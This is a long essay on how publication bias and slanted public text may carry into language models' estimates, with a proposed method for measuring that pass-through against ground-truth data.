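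Eagle and Sherry (2026) found that the problem persists. In *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, they examined 61 releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease of people exposed to repeated blows to the head. In 39 of them, the causal language was stronger than in the paper's abstract. Their method scores individual words regardless of context, so "reduced" always counts as causal. The exact count therefore deserves little weight.

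All these studies treat the paper as the standard, but papers can overstate their findings too. In the 2020 study, about 40% of the 168 papers based on correlations made causal claims, so a press release could repeat one of them faithfully and still mislead. *Quality of information in news media reports*, a review of earlier studies, estimates that 51% of news reports on health treatments make causal claims from studies that were not randomised.

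The same pattern appears outside medicine. *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* found that papers contained speculation and promises much less often than press releases and news articles did. Company marketing is harder to assess because a software vendor's story about a happy customer has no peer-reviewed paper to compare it with. The vendor also chooses the customer, which adds selection bias to any exaggeration.

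An overstatement in a press release can enter a corpus several times. In Sumner's sample, a release that got any coverage led to about three news stories on average. Programs that remove duplicates miss rewritten stories, so a release and three stories that seem to confirm it independently may all derive from one sentence by a press officer.

### Who has reason to say nothing

Some of the people who know most about a practice would lose by describing it. A trading firm that publishes a profitable method lets competitors use it, and published strategies tend to earn less afterwards. A manufacturer may keep secret the settings that make its process work. Where this motive is strong, public text makes a field's best practice look worse than it is.

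Fear of liability keeps some mistakes and near misses out of print, which makes the work look safer than it is. A hospital that publishes an account of a near miss may give evidence to a future plaintiff, and an engineering firm that describes a design error takes the same risk. Fear of bad publicity can also change what people do publish. Bratton and colleagues suggest that universities once described animal experiments in human terms partly to avoid revealing that they had animal laboratories. Most of the universities in the study later committed to openness about animal research, and the share of press releases that did this fell from 36% to 21%.

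People have little to gain from writing up failed work, and doing so takes time. The FDA's files contain five negative trials of the antidepressant vilazodone, none of which was published in a journal. Outside reviewers who had read the files called the results "astonishingly unfavorable". Engineers' failed experiments also go unpublished, and usually no regulator keeps a copy. Many practitioners, such as a plumber who knows which valves stick, have never had a reason to publish what they know, even though it isn't secret.

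Omissions are harder to measure than exaggerations. A researcher can detect an exaggerated press release by comparing it with the paper, and both are public. Counting unpublished trials requires a complete register, which Turner's team had only because the law required companies to report their trials. Even that register leaves out trials that companies ran after a drug was on the market. Nobody keeps a list of all private trading methods or abandoned designs. Surveys of practitioners can help, but someone who won't publish a mistake may not admit it in a survey either.

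### Where practitioner knowledge does get out

Some institutions exist partly to overcome these motives. The law requires the FDA to disclose its reviews, and freedom-of-information requests can obtain more. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* describes a team that used such a request to obtain 38 trials of six popular antidepressants, published or not. Only 43% of the trials favoured the drug over placebo. Lawsuits can also bring internal emails and test results into court records.

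Public inquiries and accident investigators can question people who would never have written anything. In 1986, the commission on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* published the warnings about rubber seals in cold weather that engineers had given in a private conference call the night before the launch. Other systems protect the writer. NASA collects confidential safety reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers and publishes them without names. Online forums offer looser protection, since a mechanic using a pseudonym can admit to a mistake or complain about a part without involving his employer.

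Accident reports and forum threads are often the best public account of how people do a job, but they are poor evidence of how often things happen. Accident reports cover only cases where something went wrong, and people rarely start a forum thread about a boiler that works. These sources overrepresent failure, while papers and marketing overrepresent success, so combining them gives accurate frequencies only by luck.

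### Predicting the direction of error in a new field

Someone without a measured case to rely on can still make a reasonable guess at the direction of the error.

1. Put the question as a choice between two outcomes, such as a project meeting its target or missing it.
2. For each outcome, list who would write about it in public and what they would gain.
3. List who else knows about each outcome, and what they would lose by writing.
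4. Note which outcome each kind of text favours, and how much of that text is likely to survive filtering. If they all favour the same outcome, the direction is fairly clear. If they conflict, leave it open.
5. Check for anything that changes the incentives, such as a compulsory register, and when it began.
6. Look for ground truth on this question or a closely related one, and test the guess against it.

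Public text probably overstates how often a new heating system saves as much energy as its supplier promised. Suppliers and installers publicize their successes, researchers would rather report a saving than no difference, and managers who approved a disappointing system have good reason to keep quiet. Quality filters may remove much of the advertising from training data, and angry forum posts push the other way, but probably not enough to cancel the bias. Meter readings from every building in a subsidy scheme, including those with disappointing results, would show whether this guess is right.

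## How far models repeat the errors of their sources

If public text overstates how often new heating systems save as much as their suppliers promised, a model trained on that text may overstate it too. Experienced engineers discount suppliers' brochures, though, and many have explained online why they do. A model trained on both the brochures and the explanations could end up anywhere between the two.

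### What training rewards

Take the invented trade again, where 30% of projects succeed but 72% of the write-ups describe a success. When a model predicts how a write-up ends, it gives "success" some probability *q*. If *p* is the share of write-ups that do end in success, the average penalty in training is

penalty = −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. With natural logarithms, a model that predicts 72% has an average penalty of 0.59, and a model that predicts the true 30% has one of 0.97. Training would push a model that started with the truth away from it.

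This holds only for write-ups, though. A model predicts each word from all the words before it, so its predictions depend on how a text opens. A supplier's case study usually reports success, but a sentence that begins "An audit of every project in the scheme found that" may not. A model can predict the rest of that sentence well only if it has learned something about the audit's result. One model can therefore contain both the slanted rate and the true one. Which one appears in an answer depends on the wording of the question and on what post-training rewarded.

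Text also contains corrections. Turner and colleagues' comparison of published antidepressant trials with the FDA's files appeared in a journal, and many later articles cite it. A model that has learnt this can discount a favourable paper about an antidepressant. If it works through a problem in steps before answering, it can apply the same discount to a drug whose trials nobody has audited. The share of a reporting bias that remains in the model's estimates after this discounting is its *pass-through*, which can differ from one question to the next.

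Some models can even spot missing studies in a set of results when asked to look. A funnel plot shows each trial's effect against its precision, and it looks lopsided when small trials with poor results are absent. *Leveraging AI for Meta‐Analysis* tested this on Turner's antidepressant data. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified publication bias from the plot alone, while Meta's Llama did so only when also given the numbers. Because the test used one famous dataset with a real bias, it can't show how often either model would raise a false alarm.

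### Colours and unlikely events

The earliest tests used facts that anyone can check. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) had people rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, then counted phrases such as "yellow banana" in Google Books and Wikipedia. "Green banana" was more than four times as common in Google Books as "yellow banana". Writers mention colour least where it is most predictable. In Google Books, a colour word came before about 20% of mentions of things that can be any colour, such as shirts and cars, but before fewer than 6% of mentions of things with a predictable colour, such as carrots.

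The team then had three families of model, GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". The colours the models gave matched the text more closely than they matched people's ratings. This was expected, because Shwartz and Choi had already found that models of that generation overestimated rare events. The result supported the view that a model trained only on text will repeat what writers choose to mention.

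A year later, much larger models did much better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The table shows the percentage of objects for which each method's top colour was the one people rated most typical.

| | All objects | Objects with one typical colour |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts in Google Books | 36.3 | 43.9 |
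| RoBERTa (335 million parameters) | 37.6 | 42.9 |
| PaLM (540 billion), no examples | 42.6 | 53.0 |
| PaLM (540 billion), five examples | 64.9 | 80.8 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), five examples | 63.1 | 82.3 |

The comparison favours RoBERTa, because its figures use the best of several phrasings for each object, but it still did no better than counting phrases. The large models were nearly twice as accurate as RoBERTa on objects with one typical colour, which writers describe least. The team examined ten of the largest PaLM's errors on these objects and found only one clear mistake, a red picnic basket.

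Larger models seem to do more than copy their sources. With five examples, PaLM's correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.53 at 8 billion parameters to 0.66 at 540 billion, while its correlation with phrase counts fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may remember longer passages that mention an object's usual colour, or may have learnt what a word like "most" implies. They could not check either idea against the models' training text, so the phrase counts are only a stand-in for it.

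Five worked examples raised PaLM's score by 22 percentage points, though they can't teach a model the colours of hundreds of objects. Much of the correct information was therefore already in the model, but the plain question failed to bring it out.

Tests with sentences about events gave a similar result. Kauf and colleagues gave five models pairs of sentences, and in some pairs one sentence described an impossible event, such as a laptop buying a teacher. The models gave the other sentence the higher probability in 93 to 98% of these pairs, and people preferred it in all of them. When one event was only unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny, the models favored the likelier event in 74 to 84% of pairs, compared with 95% for people. The gap was smaller for larger models, but it remained for one with 30 billion parameters.

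Professional questions are almost always of the second kind. A client wants to know which of several possible things usually happens.

These experiments are dated. The newest model they tested is from 2023, and most of them measured the probability of a sentence, which is a cruder test than asking an assistant for a reasoned answer. Any current assistant can correctly state that bananas are yellow. Colours are also an easy case, because every reader knows them and text implies them in many indirect ways, from recipes to jokes. Text contains far fewer hints about how boilers fail in hard-water areas.

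### Predicting the results of experiments

Forecasting the results of new experiments is a harder test, because a model can't have memorised results that were unpublished when its training ended. The size of its error is also easy to measure.

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 70 preregistered survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. The team told GPT-4 to answer as a series of imaginary Americans, showed it each version of the experiment's message, and compared the average answers across versions. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. The later version in *Nature*, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It reports that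 the correlation stayed high for studies not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, and that the model was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts.

Correlation measures whether larger forecasts go with larger effects. It ignores scale, so a forecaster who doubled every effect could still have a perfect correlation. GPT-4 came close to doing this, with estimates around twice the real effects, as Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology pointed out in a commentary. Someone could have used its ranking to choose between two campaign messages, but its estimates would have badly misled them about whether either was worth paying for.

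Another set of experiments suggests that publication bias in GPT-4's training data can't fully explain why it overstates effects. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 156 experiments from leading journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 in place of the participants. The models reproduced 73 to 81% of the main effects, and their effects were consistently larger than the originals. Journals already overstate effects, but a model that had merely absorbed that exaggeration should have matched the published effect sizes.

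The method probably adds some of the excess. If imaginary participants differ from one another less than real people do, the same gap between two groups counts as a larger effect and reaches statistical significance more easily. This would also help explain why, in an earlier version of the study, *Can AI replace human subjects?*, GPT-4 produced significant results in 71.6% of cases where the original experiment found none. Making the imaginary participants more lifelike may not help. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that errors in the estimated effects varied widely with the intervention, the outcome and the prompt.

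Researchers can also ask a model for a forecast directly, without having it simulate participants. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the plans that economists had registered for their studies, mostly randomised trials, and asked for the expected effect and a range. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers that first became public in 2026. Each model forecast only papers released after its training data ended, and none could search the web.

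The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a simple rule that predicts the average effect in the other papers. The exaggeration had nearly disappeared. When Vivalt fitted a line relating results to forecasts, the slope was 0.86 for both Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5. Forecasts of the right size would give a slope of 1, and forecasts twice too large would give about 0.5. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges meant to contain 80% of results. The ranges contained between 75 and 83% for five of the six models, and 65% for the oldest, GPT-5.1.

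This can't be attributed entirely to newer models, because the method and the field also changed. Economists' trials differ from survey experiments, and asking for a range may encourage caution. Vivalt could also compare forecasts only with results that researchers had released. If disappointing trials take longer to appear, the released results will look too positive, and a forecaster with a similar optimistic bias will score well. This problem is probably smaller for randomised trials than for other studies. Vivalt also notes that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast, and that forecasts tended to be better for studies with longer plans.

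Performance varies with the subject, too. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reported 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics papers, but worse results on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Their models may have been trained on some of those papers. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, found that models contain considerable predictive information about some economic variables and much less about others.

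### Expecting something to happen

A slant towards success could also affect which possibilities a model considers. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) defines the "null result gap" of a literature as the share of its hypotheses that the text presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. In its example, the text presents 92% as successful and 36% hold up, so the gap is 56 percentage points. This gap describes what an AI system reads, and the system itself may not end up with the same gap.

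Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, measured how often models propose null hypotheses that a scientist would seriously bet on, such as a prediction that a widely expected effect is absent. They extracted puzzles from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, had 26 models suggest answers, and compared these with the answers of the papers' researchers. The researchers proposed such a hypothesis in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the researchers had proposed one, none of the models did.

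Models that reason before answering produced hypotheses as varied as the researchers' own, while simpler models kept suggesting much the same ideas. Neither type proposed many nulls, and research agents that could search the web rarely proposed them either. Bao and colleagues suggest that unpublished null results are one cause of this shortage. They also considered whether post-training contributes by making models too agreeable, but models without post-training did not consistently propose more nulls.

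This is better evidence of what models pay attention to than of what they believe. A scientist may think most effects in a field don't exist and still propose the ones that might, because those are worth testing.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol erred in the opposite direction when asked for probabilities in biology, giving values that were too low. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave the models hypotheses such as "drug D reduces the activity of gene G in this line of cancer cells", along with up to 16 results from related experiments. Half of the hypotheses were true. Both models could tell better hypotheses from worse ones. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Opus 5 gave the true one the higher probability about 75% of the time. But neither model's forecasts scored significantly better than answering 50%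 every time. The score was the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false).

The models' low probabilities may have been sensible for a laboratory where most drugs don't affect most genes. The team deliberately balanced true and false hypotheses in the set, although they aren't balanced in the original data. But telling the models to start from 50% improved their probabilities only modestly and made them worse at ranking the hypotheses. So it isn't safe to assume that every model is optimistic about all scientific claims, or to subtract a fixed amount from any probability it gives.

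*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a direct test in medicine, in which models predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials. The hypothesis is that models will overestimate the chances of success for trials that failed. Any forecaster who can't perfectly separate failures from successes will do this, so that result alone would prove little. It would be more informative to compare the average forecast for all the trials with the share that succeeded.

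### Summarising slanted papers

People often give a model a paper and ask what it found, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory. The paper may still contain spin, and the model's summary may add more.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the studies supported. For example, a summary might change "the treatment reduced pain in these patients" to "the treatment reduces pain", which no longer limits the finding to the patients studied. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in models' summaries as in people's. Most models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and newer ones tended to be worse.

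This error resembles the exaggeration that Sumner and colleagues found in university press releases, and models may have learnt it from popular science writing. But post-training could just as easily produce it, since raters may prefer a short, confident sentence to one full of qualifications. The study wasn't designed to separate the two causes.

Models can also repeat spin from the paper itself. Perlis (2025) notes in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* that people who read an abstract with spin are more likely to believe the results were favourable. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on medical abstracts. All were more susceptible to spin than human readers, and some of the spin carried over into the plain-language summaries they wrote.

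The same models could generally recognise spin when asked to, and suitable prompts reduced its effect on their answers. Perlis used a language model to detect spin. As with PaLM and the colours, the models had the ability but didn't use it when asked an ordinary question. A doctor who asks a model whether an abstract overstates its results may get a more critical reading than one who asks only how well the drug works. Both studies tested models that are now more than a year old, so current ones could do better or worse.

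### Facts that appear rarely

A model can also be wrong because its training data contained very little on the subject. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the team estimated that they would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to answer questions about the rarest facts well. Giving models relevant documents made them much less dependent on what they had memorised.

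*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of this research, explains why rare facts are hard to learn. The expected adjustment a fact makes to the model's internal numbers is proportional to how often the fact appears. A rare fact makes small, irregular adjustments, which later text may overwrite. Training also favours plausible guesses over specific memories, because the model can lower its penalty by predicting something generic, for instance that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant, without knowing who the person was.

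According to the survey, models may do well on bar exam questions but invent answers about local statutes, lower-court procedures and rarely cited cases. Lawyers use these details daily, but few people write about them, even though they are public.

Badhe and colleagues describe further losses after pretraining. Feedback from raters can teach a model to hedge on obscure questions or to write in a generic style that omits specific details. Programs that generate text also commonly exclude words below some probability threshold, which may include the correct but unusual one.

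Ignorance of this kind needs a different remedy from skew. If a model lacks the filing rules of a county court, one copy of the rules will fix the gap, and a web search may find them. But when a model overestimates how common a much-discussed disease is because it was trained on too much text about it, a search may return more of the same. Correcting the estimate would require text selected in some other way.

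The two problems can also combine. A model with no training text about a particular product has to base its estimates on text about similar products. Most of that text may be advertising, which would slant the estimates.

### What scale and reasoning can recover

Some researchers expect larger models and longer reasoning to remove these errors. The colour experiments are good evidence for this. The phrase "green banana" is more common in text than "yellow banana", yet large models learnt the right colours from text because enough other sentences implied them. The economic forecasts are also consistent with this view. Models predicted new trials to within a few hundredths of a standard deviation, which was more accurate than repeating the average published claim. On the same 21 papers, the average squared error fell from 0.030 for GPT-5.1 to 0.021 for Astra, although most of the improvement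 came between GPT-5.1 and the next models, and the later ones differed little.

The opposing argument is that no program can recover what its text doesn't determine. In the invented trade, a model with more parameters will estimate the 72% more precisely, and one that reasons longer can list the true rates that might have produced it, but choosing between those rates requires other evidence. This argument is correct, but it applies only when the corpus has no such evidence, and the banana example shows how easy it is to underestimate the indirect evidence that a trillion words may contain.

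An experiment by Igoe and colleagues helps show which errors training can fix. They trained an open model, Qwen3, on biological hypotheses with known outcomes and rewarded accurate probabilities. The best version scored 0.177, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. They then trained a version on two fields of biology and tested it on a third. The correction for general overconfidence or underconfidence carried over, but the model lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true, because that depends on knowledge of the particular field.

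Neither position explains the overgeneralised summaries or the missing null hypotheses very well. A model summarising a paper can draw on the study's limits in the text, yet newer models tended to overgeneralise more. Reasoning made hypotheses more varied but didn't add null hypotheses. These look like response habits that instructions or further training might change, as prompts did for spin, but that may persist in more capable models.

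For a professional question, it helps to ask whether public text contains any evidence of the truth. The antidepressant record is slanted, but a regulator's files exposed the slant and many papers discuss it, so a capable model has enough information to correct for it. In other cases there is less evidence. A trial may be registered but never published, or a product may disappear from a catalogue without explanation. A model might use such signs to estimate how often things fail in a trade, but what the people involved learnt from the failures would be much harder to infer. If a manufacturer announced twelve new pump seals and still sells only one, a model can guess that the others disappointed, but it can't tell which compound cracked or at what temperature.

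## Testing a model against facts the public record gets wrong

One person can test in about a week whether a model repeats the slant of public text about a particular field. The tester collects facts that the public record gets wrong, asks the model about them, and checks whether its errors are in the same direction as those in the text. Finding the facts takes most of the week, and asking the questions takes an afternoon with a short script or a day or two by hand.

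### Choosing the quantities

The best questions have a percentage as the answer, such as the share of new heating systems that save as much energy as the supplier promised. The correct answer can come from a complete register or from administrative data such as insurance claims or warranty returns. A company can use its own job records, which are unlikely to be in a model's training data. Where nobody keeps records, the usual fallback is a survey of practitioners.

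The list should also include facts that public text gets right, and some that it gets wrong in the opposite direction. If public text exaggerated success on every item, a model that was optimistic about everything would look the same as one that had learned the exaggeration from that text.

Each item also needs a reporting ratio, which is the odds of success in the text divided by the true odds. The tester can estimate the odds in the text by reading a hundred documents of the kind the model probably learnt from and counting the outcomes. If about three quarters of them describe a success, this sample estimates the natural logarithm of the ratio to within about 0.5.

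A tester can sometimes use counts that other people have published. The psychology figures in *Dead Science Walking*, 92% successful in the text and 36% on replication, give an odds ratio of about 20. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites positive results in 96% of ordinary psychology papers and 44% of registered reports, a format in which the journal guarantees publication whatever the outcome. Those figures give an odds ratio of about 31. The analysis below uses only the natural logarithms of these ratios, 3.0 and 3.4, which are fairly close. For news, Our World in Data took its death counts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and its article counts from Media Cloud, an online news archive. A tester could do the same for other subjects.

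### Predicting, then asking

Before asking any questions, the tester should write down which way the model will err on each item if it has absorbed the public record's slant, how to score the answers, and when to discard an answer. Otherwise the tester can too easily find an explanation for any result.

Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, used this method on current models. They asked the models for the populations of small areas in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Their first study covered 30 census tracts. For a second study of 300 tracts, they fixed their hypotheses, tests and exclusion rules in writing before sending any prompts.

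The model should give a best estimate and a range, for instance as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, a small test on the classification of birds, uses this format. The prompt has to state the units and explain that the range is for the average over all projects, since the model may otherwise give a range that reflects how much individual projects differ.

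Asking a model for a percentage outright is better than asking about one case many times and counting the answers. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of asking on ten large US datasets. In one, they asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and took the model's probability of answering "yes" as its estimate. In the other, they asked for the probability itself. On the simpler tasks, the best model scored 22 out of 100 with the first method and 41 with the second.

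Wording can change a model's answer a good deal. In the second Cook County study, 60 of the tracts contained only one "block group", the next smaller census unit, so both names referred to the same piece of land. The three models that Shah and colleagues tested gave typical estimates 17 to 29% lower when the prompt said "block group" instead of "tract". A tester should therefore word each question three or four ways. For a percentage, the most useful variation is to ask both how many projects succeed and how many fail. The two answers should add up to 100%, and any gap comes from the wording or from random variation.

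Adding wordings and items is a better use of time than repeating the same prompt, which helps much less. Averaging twelve answers about a tract instead of three reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's typical error on population only from 0.180 to 0.178 on a logarithmic scale.

The tester should ask each question twice, once with web search off and once with it on, each time in a new conversation. The answers without search show what the model learned in training, while those with search are closer to what a user would get. The tester should also save the addresses of the pages the model opened. Search doesn't always help. When Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 web access for 11 tasks on which it had scored zero, it scored zero again on all of them. That model dates from 2025, and newer ones may search better.

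A tester with some programming experience can start from folktexts, a software package that asks models such questions and scores the answers against US Census data. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) released it in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*.

### Scoring accuracy and ranges

The accuracy score is based on the average distance between the model's estimates and the truth. A score means little without a simple rule to compare it with. On 63 of their harder tasks, Plečko and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini with a rule that gave every subgroup the overall average, so that a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old were assigned the same chance of diabetes. The rule scored 46 out of 100, more than either model. It had an advantage because it used the true average, which a user might not know.

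A model is well calibrated if its ranges contain the true value about as often as their stated confidence level implies. If a model gives 80% ranges for 40 items, about 32 should contain the true value, though chance could easily put the count anywhere from 27 to 37. A model can estimate well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated how often AI agents succeed at computer security tasks. Their estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 or more, but their ranges contained the true rate in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

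Calibration also differs widely between models from the same company, so a result for one model can't be assumed to hold for a smaller one. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was about 9 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 34 for its smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.6 had a gap of 7 points, and a human tester had the smallest gap.

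### Scoring direction

Two models with the same average error can need different treatment. Random errors suggest that a model lacks knowledge, which a few relevant documents may fix. If the errors follow the reporting ratio instead, this suggests the model learned the skew in public text, and more text of the same kind won't correct it. These errors also accumulate over many decisions, while random ones tend to cancel.

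A regression can separate the two. The one below is an illustration and not an established method, and nobody has yet validated it on real models. It uses the *logit* of a percentage, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The logit of 50% is 0, that of 75% is about 1.1, and that of 25% is about −1.1. Multiplying the true odds by the reporting ratio, as in the selection model, becomes an addition on the logit scale. If a model passes on some fraction *k* of that step, then

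logit(model) − logit(truth) = *a* + *k* · ln(reporting ratio).

Here *k* is the pass-through, and *a* is any error that all the items share. The table gives eight invented items about heating work, all with good outcomes. A ratio below 1 means that text covers the outcome less than its alternative, as when nobody writes about a fault that a restart fixed.

| Invented item | Truth (%) | Reporting ratio | Share in text (%) | Model's answer (%) | Error (logit) |
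|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system saves what the supplier promised | 30 | 8 | 77 | 55 | 1.05 |
| Pilot leads to a larger order | 55 | 4 | 83 | 75 | 0.90 |
| Project stays within budget | 35 | 2 | 52 | 40 | 0.21 |
| Customer renews the service contract | 70 | 1 | 70 | 75 | 0.25 |
| Installation finishes on the planned day | 40 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 0.00 |
| Boiler passes inspection without a repair | 60 | 1/2 | 43 | 55 | −0.20 |
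| Service call needs no new parts | 25 | 1/4 | 8 | 15 | −0.64 |
| Fault clears after a restart | 45 | 1/8 | 9 | 25 | −0.90 |

For the new system, the logit of the model's 55% is 0.20 and that of the true 30% is −0.85, so the error is 1.05. The logarithm of the ratio is ln 8, or 2.08. Fitting a straight line through all eight pairs, which any spreadsheet can do, gives *k* = 0.48 and *a* = 0.08. The fit is also easy to do by hand here because the logarithms of the eight ratios add up to zero. This makes *a* the average error, and *k* the sum of each error times the logarithm of its ratio, divided by the sum of the squared logarithms (6.46 / 13.45).

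A *k* of 0.48 means that the model reproduces about half of the text's slant on the logit scale, so its answers lie about midway between the truth and the text. Where the text multiplies the odds by 8, the model multiplies them by about 2.7 (8 to the power 0.48). A *k* near 0 would mean that the model had corrected for the slant or never absorbed it, and a *k* near 1 that it repeats the text. A *k* above 1 would mean that it exaggerates the slant, and a *k* below 0 that it overcorrects. The *a* of 0.08 makes the odds 9% too high on every item, which is negligible. Because all the outcomes are good news, a large *a* with a small *k* would suggest that the model is generally optimistic.

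If the model had answered 13% instead of 55% on the new system, and 39% instead of 15% on the service calls, its errors on the logit scale would have been about the same size, but *k* would have dropped to about 0.02. A *k* that low would give no sign that the model had inherited the slant.

Two training experiments give some support for using the logarithm of a ratio. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on text that contained some facts more often than others. Their error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of how much more popular the competing fact was. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes further training of existing models on 4,000 sentences. Varying only how often a cue appeared with the right or the wrong name shifted the models' later preferences between the names. Both experiments are about confusing one fact with another, so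 they don't show that estimates of how common something is follow the same rule. The closest precedent for the regression is Sungmin Lee's proposal, in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, to check whether models err more in medical subfields with more publication bias. Lee did not run the test.

A positive *k* doesn't prove that the training text caused the errors, because people make similar ones. According to *CogBias* (2026), people overestimate memorable dangers such as plane crashes and homicides, and researchers have linked such misjudgements to media coverage since 1979. The raters who score a model's answers in post-training may share them. Giving the same questions to a few experienced colleagues and calculating their *k* provides a useful comparison. A model's *k* of 0.5 looks better if theirs is 0.7.

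### OpenEstimate

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published test to this procedure. It has 178 questions from three datasets: salaries from the job site Glassdoor, company funding from the financial database PitchBook, and measurements from NHANES, a US government health survey. The team filtered the data by up to three randomly chosen conditions to make questions that no article was likely to answer. One example is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and whose blood mercury falls in a certain range. They kept a combination of conditions only if it moved the average by at least 5%.

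The models gave each answer as a probability distribution and chose its shape, centre and width. The team then compared the models' error with the error from averaging five records drawn at random from the right group. The table shows how often o4-mini came closer to the truth than an average of five or thirty records.

| Dataset | Closer than 5 records (%) | Closer than 30 records (%) |
|---|---|---|
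| Health (NHANES) | 74 | 38 |
| Company funding (PitchBook) | 51 | 51 |
| Salaries (Glassdoor) | 37 | 9 |

On company funding, the extra records made no difference, presumably because a few very large deals can distort an average of thirty records. Across all the models, Renda and colleagues judge a model's estimate to be about as useful as five real records, which helps when records are expensive. Combining o4-mini's estimate with real records beat using the records alone in 50 to 82% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the number of records.

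The uncertainty ranges a model gave were a reasonable guide to its error on health but not consistently on salaries or company funding. Changing the system prompt, reasoning effort or answer format made no important difference.

Every model also tended to overestimate. If a model's distributions are right, the truth should fall in their lowest quarter 25% of the time, but it fell there more often for every model. This looks like skew inherited from public text. That is easy to explain for company funding, since the press reports large deals more than small ones, but the models also overestimated on health, where it is less clear why text would skew high. The team didn't measure what public text implies about any of these quantities, so nobody can calculate *k* from their results.

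The version of *OpenEstimate* for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference still covers six models, none newer than 2025. There appear to be no published results for later models, but the code is public, so anyone could run it on a current one.

### How the test can mislead

The ground truth may be in the training text. A model that gives the right figure may have memorised it, and would still be wrong about a similar fact that no agency had published. Testers can avoid this problem by using unpublished records, figures released after the model's training ended, or randomly filtered figures like those in *OpenEstimate*. They can also check whether any answers exactly match a published number. In their first study, Shah and colleagues compared the two main models' answers with four published figures for each tract and found no exact match, which is good evidence that the models were estimating.

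Surveys of practitioners record what people say they do. An engineer who skips some valves may report checking all of them because he knows he should, and investors may describe methods that don't match their trades. Asking about the last job instead of the usual one helps a little. It is better to compare a few of the answers with time sheets, invoices or orders, and to drop the questions whose answers differ badly from those records.

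Prompts can give the answer away. A question that mentions "suppliers' exaggerated claims" nudges the model toward a low number, and so does asking ten questions about disappointing results in one conversation. The remedy is to have someone who hasn't seen the predictions write the prompts.

A model that knows little often gives a typical value. In the Cook County study, a tenfold difference in population between block groups became about a fourfold difference in GPT-6.1 Sol's answers and a 2.2-fold difference in those of xAI's Grok 4.7. This is sensible under uncertainty, but it can look like pass-through. Suppose a model halves every logit, so that it answers 25% where the truth is 10% and 75% where the truth is 90%. If the rare outcomes on the list are also the over-reported ones, as homicide is among causes of death, *k* will be positive even for a model trained on no newspapers. The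 list should therefore include rare and common outcomes at every level of reporting ratio, as the invented list roughly does. Adding logit(truth) to the regression as a second predictor removes most of the remaining bias.

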